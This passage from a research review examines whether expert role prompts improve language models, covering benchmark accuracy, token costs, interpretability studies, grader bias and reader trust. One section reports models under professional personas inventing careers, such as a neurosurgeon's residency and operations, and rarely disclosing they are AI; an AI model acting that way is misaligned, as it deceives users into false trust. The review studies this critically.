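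The matched profile came out ahead in climate science. But with nine sets and four comparisons each, a few differences will look significant by chance, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. In medicine, accuracy fell by 4.2 points when the collection had a profile for the exact specialty, such as a cardiologist for a heart question, and by 0.9 when Kassis had to use a more general medical role. Both falls could be chance, but if specialized expertise helped, the closer matches should have done better.

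The profiles made the model write more, but the extra reasoning didn't produce more correct answers. With the matched profile, the model produced 1.5 to 2.3 times as many tokens as at baseline, counting its reasoning before the answer, and each answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. On a subset of SuperGPQA, the typical length of its reasoning more than doubled. Hu and colleagues had suggested that any long, structured text might get some models to reason more. That seems to have happened here, since the general guide and the unrelated profiles raised costs by similar amounts.

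Failed requests could have produced a false benefit in the experiment. On the first attempt at SuperGPQA, errors at the service running the model caused 27.9% of the baseline requests to fail, compared with 1.2% of the requests with a matched profile. Counting these failures as wrong answers would have made the profile appear to raise accuracy from 54.0% to 71.6%. But the general guide and the unrelated profiles did just as well on the first attempt, so expertise wasn't the reason. Kassis doesn't know why longer prompts failed less often. He repeated the failed requests before comparing accuracy.

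Kassis works at K-Dense, the organization that made the profiles, so he had more reason to hope for a gain than for this result. However, outsiders can't check his raw logs, and he tested only one model. His scoring also couldn't measure the design of an experiment or the clarity of an explanation, where a description of good professional practice might help most.

### The missing ten points in bioinformatics

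The profile did much worse on a second test, in which the model worked as an agent. Kassis gave the agent 60 bioinformatics problems, each with a dataset to analyze, and let it run programs over many steps. He ran every problem three times with the bioinformatician profile and three times at baseline, without it. The agent solved 46.7% of the problems with the profile and 56.7% at baseline. The profile lowered the score by 11.7 points in the first run and 18.3 in the second, but did not lower it in the third.

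The role may have lowered scores by using up tokens rather than by making the model a worse bioinformatician. Each attempt had a limit of 600,000 tokens and 35 minutes, and an attempt that reached either limit without an answer scored zero. The software resent the whole profile at every turn. A typical profile is about 4,800 tokens long and the agent took about 21 turns, so the profile alone would use about 100,000 tokens, a sixth of the allowance. In the first run, attempts with the profile used about 88,000 more tokens on average than baseline attempts.

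Over all three runs, the results were:

| | Baseline | Matched profile |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 180 | 180 |
| Stopped by the token limit | 44 | 63 |
| Stopped by the time limit | 17 | 25 |
| Solved | 102 | 84 |

The profile led to 27 more stopped attempts and 18 fewer solved problems, so the stops are more than enough to account for the loss. Among the attempts that did not hit a limit, the agent solved 86% at baseline and 91% with the profile. The higher rate doesn't show that the profile improved the agent's reasoning, because the attempts that finished with the profile may have been on easier problems. Resending the profile doesn't directly explain the extra time-limit stops, but the profile may have led the agent to run more checks, which is good practice when there is enough time but a bad idea with only 35 minutes.

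Anyone working under similar token and time limits can expect this loss. But it is weak evidence about whether a bioinformatician's profile harms a model's knowledge of bioinformatics. A fairer test of that would give both versions enough tokens and time to finish.

### The title and the information

A detailed expert prompt combines a title with information, and either could be responsible for a gain. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study, a model wrote the specialized roles after being given samples to imitate. One sample was for a task that requires answering from a passage that contradicts known facts. It described an expert in applying information from such passages, "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". This description is an instruction for answering correctly, and it would probably work as well without the words "You are an expert in".

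Expert roles helped or did no harm on that task in all nine models, but in physics and engineering they either hurt or didn't help. The sample role for a question about an elastic collision was an expert in elastic collisions, which only repeats information already in the question. This difference fits the idea that a role helps when it gives the model useful information about the task, though the researchers didn't test the titles and the information separately.

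To separate the effect of the title from that of the information, researchers would need four prompts: neither title nor information, the title alone, the information alone, and both. Kassis's experiment lacked only the prompt with information alone, because even the general guide began by calling the model an experienced research scientist. The role sentence, which gave only the title, lowered average accuracy by about 0.2 points, and adding the rest of the matched profile lowered it by another 0.5.

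The profiles contain real information. The bioinformatician profile, for example, lists reasons why few sequences in a sample might match the reference genome, such as contamination or a reference from the wrong species. But most of a 2,500-word profile is irrelevant to any one question, and a model may already know the relevant part. Kassis suggests letting an agent look up only the sections it needs, though he hasn't tested this.

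Information written for a particular kind of task has improved performance far more than any expert title has in a large, controlled test. *SkillsBench* (2026) tests agents on 87 tasks with and without "skills", which are written procedures they can follow. Procedures that people had selected and checked raised performance by 16.6 percentage points on average, and concise ones worked better than exhaustive documentation. Comparing these procedures with expert titles isn't quite fair, since a procedure that closely fits a task does part of the work for the model, but that may not matter to a user who just wants better answers.

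*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that in a round of the benchmark with 86 tasks, procedures from people raised the success rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, while procedures the models wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. If the models had already known the right procedure and only needed a reminder, their own versions should have helped. So people's procedures probably gave the models something they lacked, or at least couldn't pick out by themselves. But on 16 of 84 tasks, agents performed worse with the procedures. The largest fall, 39.3 points, was on a task the model could already do well, where the procedure conflicted with its approach.

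Users can also supply information through their questions. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs reward expertise*, argues that knowing the field is the most important skill in prompting. His example is a conversation between the mathematician Terence Tao and ChatGPT about a newly found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomials. Tao wrote short messages, asked whether particular ideas would work, and remarked when a reply looked more complicated than he had hoped. He almost never took the model's suggestions about what to try next. Goedecke, a programmer, says he couldn't have got as far as Tao even with unlimited use of the same model, and that programmers who know their own code can get further with a model in the same way.

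Goedecke bases this opinion on one striking conversation and his own experience, and it combines two explanations. He thinks Tao's way of writing signalled expertise, so ChatGPT answered as if to a mathematician. This is close to the theory that a model infers what kind of text it is in, except that here it would infer this from the user's questions instead of a title. But Tao also contributed mathematics by choosing which ideas to pursue and noticing which replies looked wrong. Goedecke concludes that the information is already in the model and that it takes a very smart person to get it out. It is hard to say how much came from the model and how much from Tao.

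Researchers could test the signal by sending a model the same mathematical question in a specialist's words, in an amateur's words, and in an amateur's words with an expert role added. If the role closed most of the gap between the answers to the first two, adding a title would be an easy substitute for writing like a specialist. The role still couldn't replace Tao's later messages, because he wrote them in response to what was wrong with the model's replies.

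## What a role changes inside the model

*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes several chatbot characters, all running on the same model, that were asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3. Only the advanced physics student volunteered that the answer is different in the floating-point arithmetic computers use. The other characters addressed this only after a follow-up question about JavaScript. The role therefore changed what the model's answers included rather than the knowledge available to it.

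A role prompt can change a model's answer by improving its access to knowledge, by changing its style, or simply because any extra text might affect the answer. Someone who saw only the first round of answers could have concluded that the role had improved the model's access to knowledge of computing. To tell these explanations apart, researchers can look at what the model computes between reading the prompt and answering.

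For each token, a model keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them in a series of layers. Most layers have an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part, which processes each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into a score for every possible next token.

### Copying part of one run into another

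Activation patching is a way to find out which parts of a model carry the effect of a role. It works like this:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question with the role "You are a good student" and save its activations. Suppose it correctly answers B.
2. Give it the same question with "You are a bad student". Suppose it now answers A.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the output of one part, such as the MLP in layer 2, with the output saved from the first run. Let the model compute everything after that as usual.
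4. Measure how far the score of the correct answer rises.

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, measured the rise relative to the average score of all four options:

Δ = (change in the correct option's score) − (change in the average score)

Suppose options A to D score 2.0, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.0 in the bad student's run, an average of 1.0. After the patch they score 1.9, 2.3, 0.4 and 0.2, an average of 1.2. B is now the top answer, and Δ = (2.3 − 1.6) − (1.2 − 1.0) = 0.5. If the patch had raised all four scores equally, Δ would be zero.

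Poonia and Jain mainly studied a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Patching had the largest effects in the early MLP layers (1 to 3) and the middle attention layers (9 to 11). In the first MLP layer, patching only the position of the role word, such as "good", worked almost as well as patching every position. The early layers had no direct effect on the answer's score, so their influence must have passed through later ones. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLP layers turn the role word into a richer representation of its meaning, which the middle attention layers use to shape the answer.

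The early-layer result isn't very surprising, since the two prompts differed in a single word and any difference in the answers had to start at that word. The route through the middle layers is more informative, but the role word's contribution along that route could be knowledge, tone or noise.

The traced effect was also tiny. Of about 14,000 MMLU questions, the model got 272 right only as the good student and 245 right only as the bad student, a net difference of 27. Author inference should have produced a much larger drop for the bad student. The meaning of the words did affect the model's answers, because replacing "good" with the near-synonym "sharp" changed far fewer results. However, none of the 16 student identities was an expert, and the patching used only questions that the first identity got right and the second got wrong.

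### Skill in chess records

The clearest evidence that a model can infer skill comes from chess. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models to predict the next character in the records of 16 million games from the website Lichess. The training text contained only the moves, without the rules or the players' ratings.

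Karvonen then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell whether a player's rating was below 1550 or above 2050. On the larger model, it was right 90.5% of the time. A probe on a copy with random weights was right 69.3% of the time, so some clues to strength are easy to pick up from the text, but training the model raised the probe's accuracy considerably.

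A probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To test that, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. He added the resulting "skill vector" to the model's activations while it played, or subtracted it. The opponent was the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, and some games started after 20 random moves. The larger model's win rates, in percent, were:

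| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

Random moves look like those of bad players, and the probe classified 99.4% of randomly started games as low-skill. So the model seems to have been playing badly because it was predicting bad players, and raising its internal estimate of their skill restored much of its ability. In games from the standard position, the estimate was already high enough that raising it could help only a little, while lowering it could do much more harm. Author inference predicts this pattern. Damaged activations might explain the harm, although Karvonen kept more than 98% of the moves legal. Damage wouldn't explain why raising the estimate improved play so much after random moves.

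An expert prompt is a much weaker signal of skill than a chess record. The moves in a record show skill directly, since a weak player can't produce strong ones for long, whereas anybody can write "You are an expert". The prompt is more like a game record that begins with the players' own claims about their ratings, some of them exaggerated. The model would have to learn from its training data how much weight to give those claims. Karvonen also changed the model's internal estimate of skill directly, so his experiment shows what would follow if a role raised that estimate, but not that a role does raise it.

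### Where professional roles lie

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) maps 275 roles, from lawyer and reviewer to ghost and leviathan, in three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers wrote five system prompts for each role and combined them with 240 questions, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" A model grader labelled how fully each answer expressed the role, and the researchers averaged the tested model's activations over the answers that expressed it. This average is the role's vector, which gives its position in what they call persona space.

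Lu and colleagues then looked for the direction along which the roles varied most. In all three models it ran from roles such as bard, trickster and ghost to roles such as analyst, reviewer and consultant. The default assistant was almost at the professional end. They defined the Assistant Axis by subtracting the average role from the default assistant, which gave a similar direction.

The roles of lawyer and researcher are also near the assistant end, and the models usually kept their identity as an AI when they took on such roles. The researchers told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, and it answered that a lab at Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo.

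Some of this seems to predate post-training. Lu and colleagues pushed two base models towards the assistant end and had them complete the words "My job is to". The completions more often described supportive and professional roles, such as therapist and consultant. The assistant may therefore be built partly from helpful professionals the base model had already learned to imitate.

This fits the idea that roles have little effect on accuracy because the default assistant already answers much like an expert.

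However, roles that are close in this space are mostly similar in character. The researchers chose questions to bring out differences in attitude and manner, not in knowledge of subjects like tax law. The main directions of persona space also account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, and Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the answers. Two roles could be close together on the axis and still differ in how well the model recalls medicine.

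A role's closeness to the assistant persona does not guarantee a small effect. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) places the librarian, along with the professor and the academic, among the personas nearest the assistant. Yet in Salomon and colleagues' tests, the librarian role lowered Claude's programming score the most. The two studies used different prompts, so this comparison is only a reason for caution about predicting a role's effect from its closeness to the assistant.

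Models do represent different professions in distinct ways. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) compared six occupations in two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama. They computed a vector for each role by subtracting the model's activations without the role from its activations with the role on the same questions. The vectors for a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law were about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 in Llama, where zero would mean the same direction. Between 36% and 84% of each role's vector, measured by squared length, lay along a direction that all six roles shared.

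Adding a whole role vector to Qwen, without any role prompt, raised the share of answers that fully expressed the role by 22.8 percentage points. The part specific to the occupation raised it by 16.9 points on its own, compared with 4.4 for the shared part. In Llama, the vectors were just as stable but barely affected the answers, so a model can represent a role without that representation having much effect on what it writes. The grader scored only whether answers were coherent and in role, so a coherent but incorrect answer that sounded like a lawyer's would have counted as a success.

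*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in the individual features of a small Gemma model. When the model played a role, such as an English teacher, it kept a core of features associated with the assistant and added features for tone and subject matter, mostly in the middle and later layers. This fits the view that a role mainly changes the manner of an answer. But the test conversations were about emotions, so specialist knowledge had little chance to appear.

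### Disturbance from any strong push

In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered neurons linked to five personality traits, such as extraversion, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both raising and lowering each trait reduced every model's accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The worst average loss was 39.5 points. Since changes in opposite directions both did harm, at least some of the loss probably came from the interference itself.

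All ten settings also improved instruction-following on average, by 11 to 15 points. This loosely fits Hu and colleagues' suggestion that following a role competes with recall, but the direction of the effect varied between models on expert-level science questions, where such competition should be easy to see. The effects on reasoning nearly disappeared in a 14-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues changed neurons directly and tested no expert roles, so their results make disturbance a plausible cause of losses but don't show that a short role prompt causes that disturbance.

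### Knowledge the default assistant can't reach

None of this work shows that an expert prompt lets a model use knowledge that the default assistant can't. To show that, researchers would need questions that a model reliably answers correctly in the role but fails under every fair prompt without a role. Two studies from 2025 come closer because they link a role's effects inside the model to correct answers.

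*Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. The role of a mathematics teacher switched on features for mathematics, tutoring and problem solving. The researchers took the features that roles had switched on and added them directly to three small models, which raised accuracy in 25 of 27 settings. The role prompts themselves raised accuracy in only 12, even though the researchers reported the best of five wordings.

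So a role can activate something relevant to the task, but Gemma2-9B could solve most of one set of arithmetic problems without a role once it had seen how to answer. With only a request to think step by step, it solved 37.5% of them. The features raised this to 45.1%, the role prompt to 75.3%, and four worked examples with no role to 81.2%. The researchers cut off every answer at 150 tokens, so some of the low scores may come from the model not finishing its working.

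Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025), in *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, report gains on knowledge questions. They built vectors for 29 occupations from questions that people in each job might ask, and added them to seven models during an MMLU test. In Qwen-7B, the mathematician vector raised the mathematics score from 24%, which is what guessing among four options would give, to about 30%. The electronics technician vector produced the same gain, and the geneticist and chemist vectors produced nearly as much, so mathematical expertise is unlikely to explain all four gains.

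Potertì and colleagues tried roughly 400 combinations of layer, position and strength for each role and model, and chose the best ones using the same questions on which they reported the gains. They had another model interpret the directions that improved scores in the matching field, and its interpretations fit the intended role for only 16% of them. They also tested removing the chosen directions. Without the dentist direction, Qwen-7B's score fell by 60% of its original value in medicine and by 67% in politics.

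## Whether readers and graders mistake style for expertise

Someone who asks a model about a sore knee must decide whether to believe the answer from its text alone, without an answer key. Researchers who study open-ended requests have a similar problem, and they often have a model grade the answers. If an expert role mainly changes the wording of an answer, readers and graders might both rate the answer higher even when it is no more correct.

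### Deeper and less clear

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues tested how persona prompts affect the grades a model's answers receive. They put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The questions covered 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Some asked for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain that gets worse on the stairs, and others for an explanation, such as how raising interest rates brings down inflation.

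GPT-4o mini answered each question under four prompts. The first was a neutral instruction with no role, and the second was a plain title such as "You are an expert economist". For the third, a program picked the role description whose wording was closest to the question's. For the fourth, another model, Gemini Flash, chose the most suitable role from a shortlist of close matches. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers on a five-point scale for six qualities, without being told which prompt had produced each one.

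| Quality | No role | Plain title | Closest wording | Role chosen by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 3.99 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.92 |
| Relevance | 4.75 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.78 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.78 | 4.81 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.51 | 4.55 |
| Correctness on time-sensitive matters | 3.95 | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.91 |
| Average, as reported | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.35 | 4.38 |

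With the role that Gemini chose, depth rose by 0.29, clarity fell by 0.35, and accuracy fell by 0.05. The average hardly changed, so anyone who looked only at that would have concluded that the role did nothing. The prompt without a role had a tiny lead, but it isn't solid, because a simple mean of the six scores is 4.33 for both prompts. Xiao and colleagues presumably weighted the scores in some other way.

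The plain title produced about two-thirds of the gain in depth and about half the loss of clarity, and it didn't change accuracy. Choosing the role more carefully mostly added more depth and reduced clarity further.

Whether a role helped depended on the type of request. On the 850 requests for advice, answers averaged 4.40 with Gemini's choice of role and 4.38 with no role. On the 284 requests for an explanation, they averaged 4.32 with the role and 4.44 without. The loss on explanations was about four times the gain on advice. The overall result was close to a tie only because three-quarters of the questions asked for advice. Someone who mostly wants explanations would do better without the role, at least by this grader's standards.

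### What a grader counts as depth

"Depth" could mean that an answer contains more correct and relevant knowledge or that it uses more specialist vocabulary. Xiao and colleagues wrote their role descriptions to encourage professional terminology and specialist framing, so the higher marks Claude Haiku gave the resulting answers for depth may partly reflect GPT-4o mini's use of that language as instructed.

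Xiao and colleagues read the answers and found that GPT-4o mini often added caveats, specialist terms, structured recommendations and broader context when it was given a role. In explanations, these additions frequently made the text harder to read without adding much information. The researchers conclude that the gains in depth seem closely tied to changes in style.

In the disease test example, a grader that didn't do the calculation might well score the wrong reply as deeper. Claude Haiku scored accuracy without an answer key, so it could mark down only the errors it recognized. The small drop in accuracy it measured might therefore be larger or smaller than the true drop.

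Length is another possible source of bias. Answers produced with the longer role descriptions were substantially longer, though Xiao and colleagues don't give the word counts. They cite earlier work showing that automated graders can reward length for its own sake, and acknowledge that their grader may have favored length, structure or professional terminology. Mistral-7B also seemed to favor longer answers in Hu and colleagues' study.

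However, a general bias toward long answers can't explain the whole pattern, because it should have raised all six scores, and Claude Haiku lowered the scores for clarity and accuracy. Asking about each quality separately probably helped limit this bias. But a bias could still affect only the score for depth, where a longer answer is easiest to mistake for a better one. Clarity also had almost no room to rise, since it started at 4.90 out of 5, whereas depth started at 3.64.

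A grader might also respond to the expert role itself if the answer reveals it. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) gave models yes-or-no questions and ethical judgments, along with answers attributed to human experts, friends or other models. The same answers shifted the models' judgments much more when they were attributed to experts than to friends or other models. On average, these answers carried no information about which option was right, so the models were responding to the label. The study didn't test grading, but an answer that begins "In my clinical practice" gives a model grader a similar label.

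Human and model graders can also reward style. In Gudibande and colleagues' study, crowd workers gave high ratings to models trained to imitate ChatGPT, although the models had gained almost no general knowledge. Hu and colleagues attributed their gains in science on MT-Bench, which a model graded, to better structure rather than new facts. A high rating for an answer written in an expert role is therefore weak evidence that the role drew out knowledge.

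Researchers could test the depth score directly, with fairly little work, by having an editor rewrite plain answers in professional language without adding facts, then having the grader score both versions. If the rewritten answers gained 0.29 points, vocabulary alone could account for Xiao and colleagues' result. Adding correct facts to a second set of plain answers would show how much content raises the score. Xiao and colleagues ran neither test, and they didn't compare Claude Haiku's scores with those of human specialists.

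### Confidence on behalf of an expert

A reader who can't judge the content of an answer may look for signs of confidence. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied whether giving a model a role changes the confidence it states. They gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all from 2024, multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, ranging from high school to doctoral level.

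The models answered ten questions at a time in the role of an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. In a separate prompt, they estimated how many of the ten questions such a person would get right. The researchers compared these estimates with the ones the models made for themselves:

Overplacement = (estimate for the role − score in the role) − (estimate for itself − its own score)

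In a made-up example, a model expects to get 6 questions right and gets 5. It expects an expert to get 9 right, but it still gets 5 when it plays the expert. Its overplacement of the expert is (9 − 5) − (6 − 5) = 3 questions. All three models tested overplaced experts and underplaced laymen, while their actual scores stayed about the same in every role.

Xu, Wen and colleagues conclude that expert roles inflate confidence, but their prompts don't quite show that. To measure accuracy, they told the model "You are a" followed by the role. To measure confidence, they described a person called A, an expert or a layman in the subject, and asked how many questions A could answer. A good estimate of A's score in physics should be higher if A is an expert in physics than if A is a layman. So the estimates may have been reasonable predictions about people, and the model simply didn't perform as well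 in the expert role as it predicted an expert would. That is a problem for the theory that a role draws out expertise, since the models evidently predicted that experts would do better.

The researchers tested demographic roles more directly, by asking the model in each role how many questions "you" could answer. Llama's and Claude's stated confidence was lower than their scores justified, by amounts that varied with the role's gender, race and age, while their accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4o's confidence varied much less. In some models, a role can therefore change stated confidence with little change in accuracy, though this part of the experiment didn't involve expertise.

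Stated confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy when the models were not assigned a role. When GPT-4o answered 100 short factual questions and rated its answers at the same time, its confidence averaged 87%, but only 31% of its answers were right. When Xu, Wen and colleagues asked it to estimate its score without answering, its estimates averaged 25%, and it got 36% right when it answered separately. Asking about confidence in a separate prompt may reveal the limits of a model's knowledge better than giving it a role.

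A model's confidence in an answer can depend on where the answer appears in the conversation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that six open models were more confident in the same candidate answer when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. The average gap was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the measure of confidence, and it can't have come from better evidence because the answer was the same. Post-training also made models more accurate but worse calibrated. The study didn't test expert roles, but its results are a reason to distrust any confidence figure that a model gives while speaking as an authority.

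### Invented careers

A professional role can also give readers a false reason to trust an answer. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025, revised September 2026) tested sixteen open models with a series of questions, starting with "How did you acquire your knowledge and expertise?" Later questions covered their reasoning, their limitations, and how they knew that their accounts of themselves were true.

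With no role, or with the role of an AI assistant, the models indicated that they were AI in 99.8% to 99.9% of their answers. Under four professional roles, the figure fell to 36.2%. It varied a great deal with the role:

| Role | First question | All four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advisor | 35.4% | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 0.6% | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 1.2% | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 3.8% | 24.0% |

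In one conversation, a model in the role of a neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years. It also acknowledged uncertainty and limits to its knowledge. A reader who had learned to watch for overconfidence could easily have found this reassuring, because modest experts talk that way.

The role prompt, "You are a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience at top medical centers," strongly encouraged this biography, and the model was never asked directly whether it was an AI. The financial advisor prompt contained a less detailed claim, so the gap between these two roles may come from the wording rather than the profession. A shorter prompt such as "You are a neurosurgeon" might have led to more disclosure.

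Diep also tried adding one sentence to the neurosurgeon prompt. When told to be honest if someone asked what they really were, the models disclosed being AI in 66.6% of answers, compared with 22.7% in a new run of the original prompt. "Always prioritize honesty" raised the figure only to 26.2%, and telling the models that they were "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered it to 12.4%. So the models could acknowledge being AI while in the role, but most needed a fairly specific instruction to do it often. That instruction raised disclosure by almost 90 points in the model that responded best, but disclosure fell by 8 points in another.

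Model size was a poor predictor of disclosure. Across the four roles, disclosure ranged from 2.8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 74.2% for DeepSeek-V3, but models of similar size often differed widely. A model grader labelled the answers and agreed with Diep's labels on 168 of the 177 answers they both judged. The grader was also one of the sixteen models tested, which could have biased some labels. However, the bias would have to be very large to explain a fall from over 99% to 36%.

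Someone who types "You are a neurosurgeon" into a chatbot knows that no surgeon is replying. The greater risk is to people who use a company's assistant without seeing its system prompt. Diep's experiment shows that models produce false credentials under these prompts, but it didn't test whether readers believe them.

### How readers judge the answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how readers interpret a model's explanations. Their 301 participants read questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities for their answers, which readers normally don't see.

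One measure of how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones was how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would achieve this 50% of the time. The readers' estimates did so about 59% to 60% of the time, and the models' internal probabilities 75% to 78%. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about the models' likely errors that the explanations failed to convey.

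In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations while keeping the answers fixed. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". People trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, although the extra words did not make the answers more accurate. Longer explanations also did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates favored the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with only the phrase, a difference that could be due to chance.

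This matters for expert prompts because GPT-4o mini wrote longer answers in Xiao and colleagues' role conditions. If readers respond to that extra length as they did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, a role could raise trust without raising accuracy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also warn that expert roles may lead people to overestimate a model's reliability. But none of these researchers compared how much readers trusted a model's answers with and without an expert role.

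Confident wording also affects whether readers rely on an answer. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual participants hard geography questions and the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's". The participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. They relied on about 65% of the replies that opened with strong certainty.

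In a separate test on MMLU questions, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong across five languages. For English, the figures were 66% reliance and 11% errors. Rathi and colleagues multiply such figures to estimate the chance that someone relies on a wrong answer:

0.66 × 0.11 ≈ 0.07

That is about 7 in every 100 strongly worded answers. The estimate combines reliance on geography questions with errors on MMLU, and it assumes that people are as likely to trust a wrong answer as a right one. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption roughly holds for readers who don't know the subject. Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely even more on plain statements such as "The answer is" than on emphatic ones. People may believe an answer even without an expert's assured tone, so removing the role wouldn't necessarily remove the excess trust.

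Mistaking style for expertise could do the most harm in medicine. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) took 150 questions and doctors' replies from an online health service and had a language model answer the same questions. Four physicians rated 56% of the model's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. Laypeople who read a mix of the doctors' replies and the model's couldn't tell them apart. They guessed the source correctly about half the time and were just as confident when they guessed wrong.

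The laypeople rated the model's low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' replies, and said they were likely to follow the advice. The model's low-accuracy answers averaged 40 words and the doctors' replies 47, so length doesn't explain the ratings. Readers did find the model's answers easier to understand. In one example, a patient asks whether lung reduction surgery will fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor answers no in clipped shorthand, explains that a collapsed lung is the usual cause, and describes draining the air with a tube. The model's answer, which reads smoothly, is that surgery may help but isn't guaranteed to.

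The "low accuracy" label was broad, however. An answer got it if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so some of these answers may not have contained a clear error. Experts also found the model's answers more thorough and accurate than the doctors' replies. Shekar and colleagues call this a bias, but the doctors' replies may have been weak. The experiment also dates from 2024 and measured what people said they would do, so it doesn't show how often current models lead patients to harmful choices.

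Shekar and colleagues also varied how the answers were labeled, and people trusted the model's high-accuracy answers more when they were labeled as a doctor's. This result comes closest to showing how an expert role affects readers, because the text stayed the same and only the stated source changed. When a model's answer describes a surgical residency, the answer itself includes that kind of label.

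In a more recent study, *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people two responses to the same query, one objectively better, and asked which they trusted more. Many chose the worse response when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable. An expert role may add detail but reduce clarity, so its effect on a layperson's trust is hard to predict. A simple, well-organized wrong answer might persuade more people than a technical one.

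People do distinguish persuasiveness from reliability, though. In an exit survey in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people in a condition where the advice was of mixed helpfulness rated AI advisers as more persuasive than human ones, by 5.3 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, but their reliability ratings were much closer, at 4.0 and 3.8.

### When the style is worth having

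Defenders of expert prompts can reasonably argue that style is part of what makes an answer useful. A person with chest pain needs to know how urgent it is, which symptoms should send them to a hospital, and what to tell the doctor. An answer that sets this out in order may be more useful than one with the same facts in a loose paragraph. The role Gemini chose raised Claude Haiku's safety score from 4.69 to 4.81 and its average score in medicine from 4.39 to 4.46. If those scores reflect what patients need, the role helped even if it drew out no new knowledge.

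Technical terms can also help readers. A lawyer reading about a contract may want the exact term because it has a settled legal meaning, and a patient who learns the name of a condition can look it up or ask a doctor about it. The grader's lower score for clarity might reflect the needs of a general reader, and a specialist could find the same answer clearer. Xiao and colleagues didn't measure whether specialists would. They recommend matching the prompt to the type of request rather than using a role by default.

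But a user can ask for these features directly. An instruction such as "List the warning signs, say when to see a doctor, and define any technical terms" specifies the useful parts of a clinician's manner without assigning the model a role, and would make it easier to check whether the answer complied. Xiao and colleagues' four prompts didn't include such an instruction, so their results can't show whether the titles contributed anything beyond it.

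Caution is especially hard to judge from the wording of a reply. A warning is informative only if it appears more often when the answer is likely to be wrong. If a model playing an expert adds "consult a professional" to every reply, the warning may still prevent harm, but it can't help a reader decide which replies to doubt.

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether readers judge answers better when the caution in the wording varies with the model's confidence. They selected cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, so that "I am not sure" went with low confidence and "I am sure" with high confidence. Readers' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately than with the models' default explanations. This was a simulation using judgments the researchers had already collected, and it relied on probabilities that chatbots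 don't normally display. Still, it is good evidence that readers can use an expert's way of expressing doubt when it matches the model's confidence.

Participants were better at judging when to trust the model, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no better. They mostly lacked specialist knowledge, and when they overruled the model, their answers were right only 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful is most useful to people who can check the answer elsewhere.

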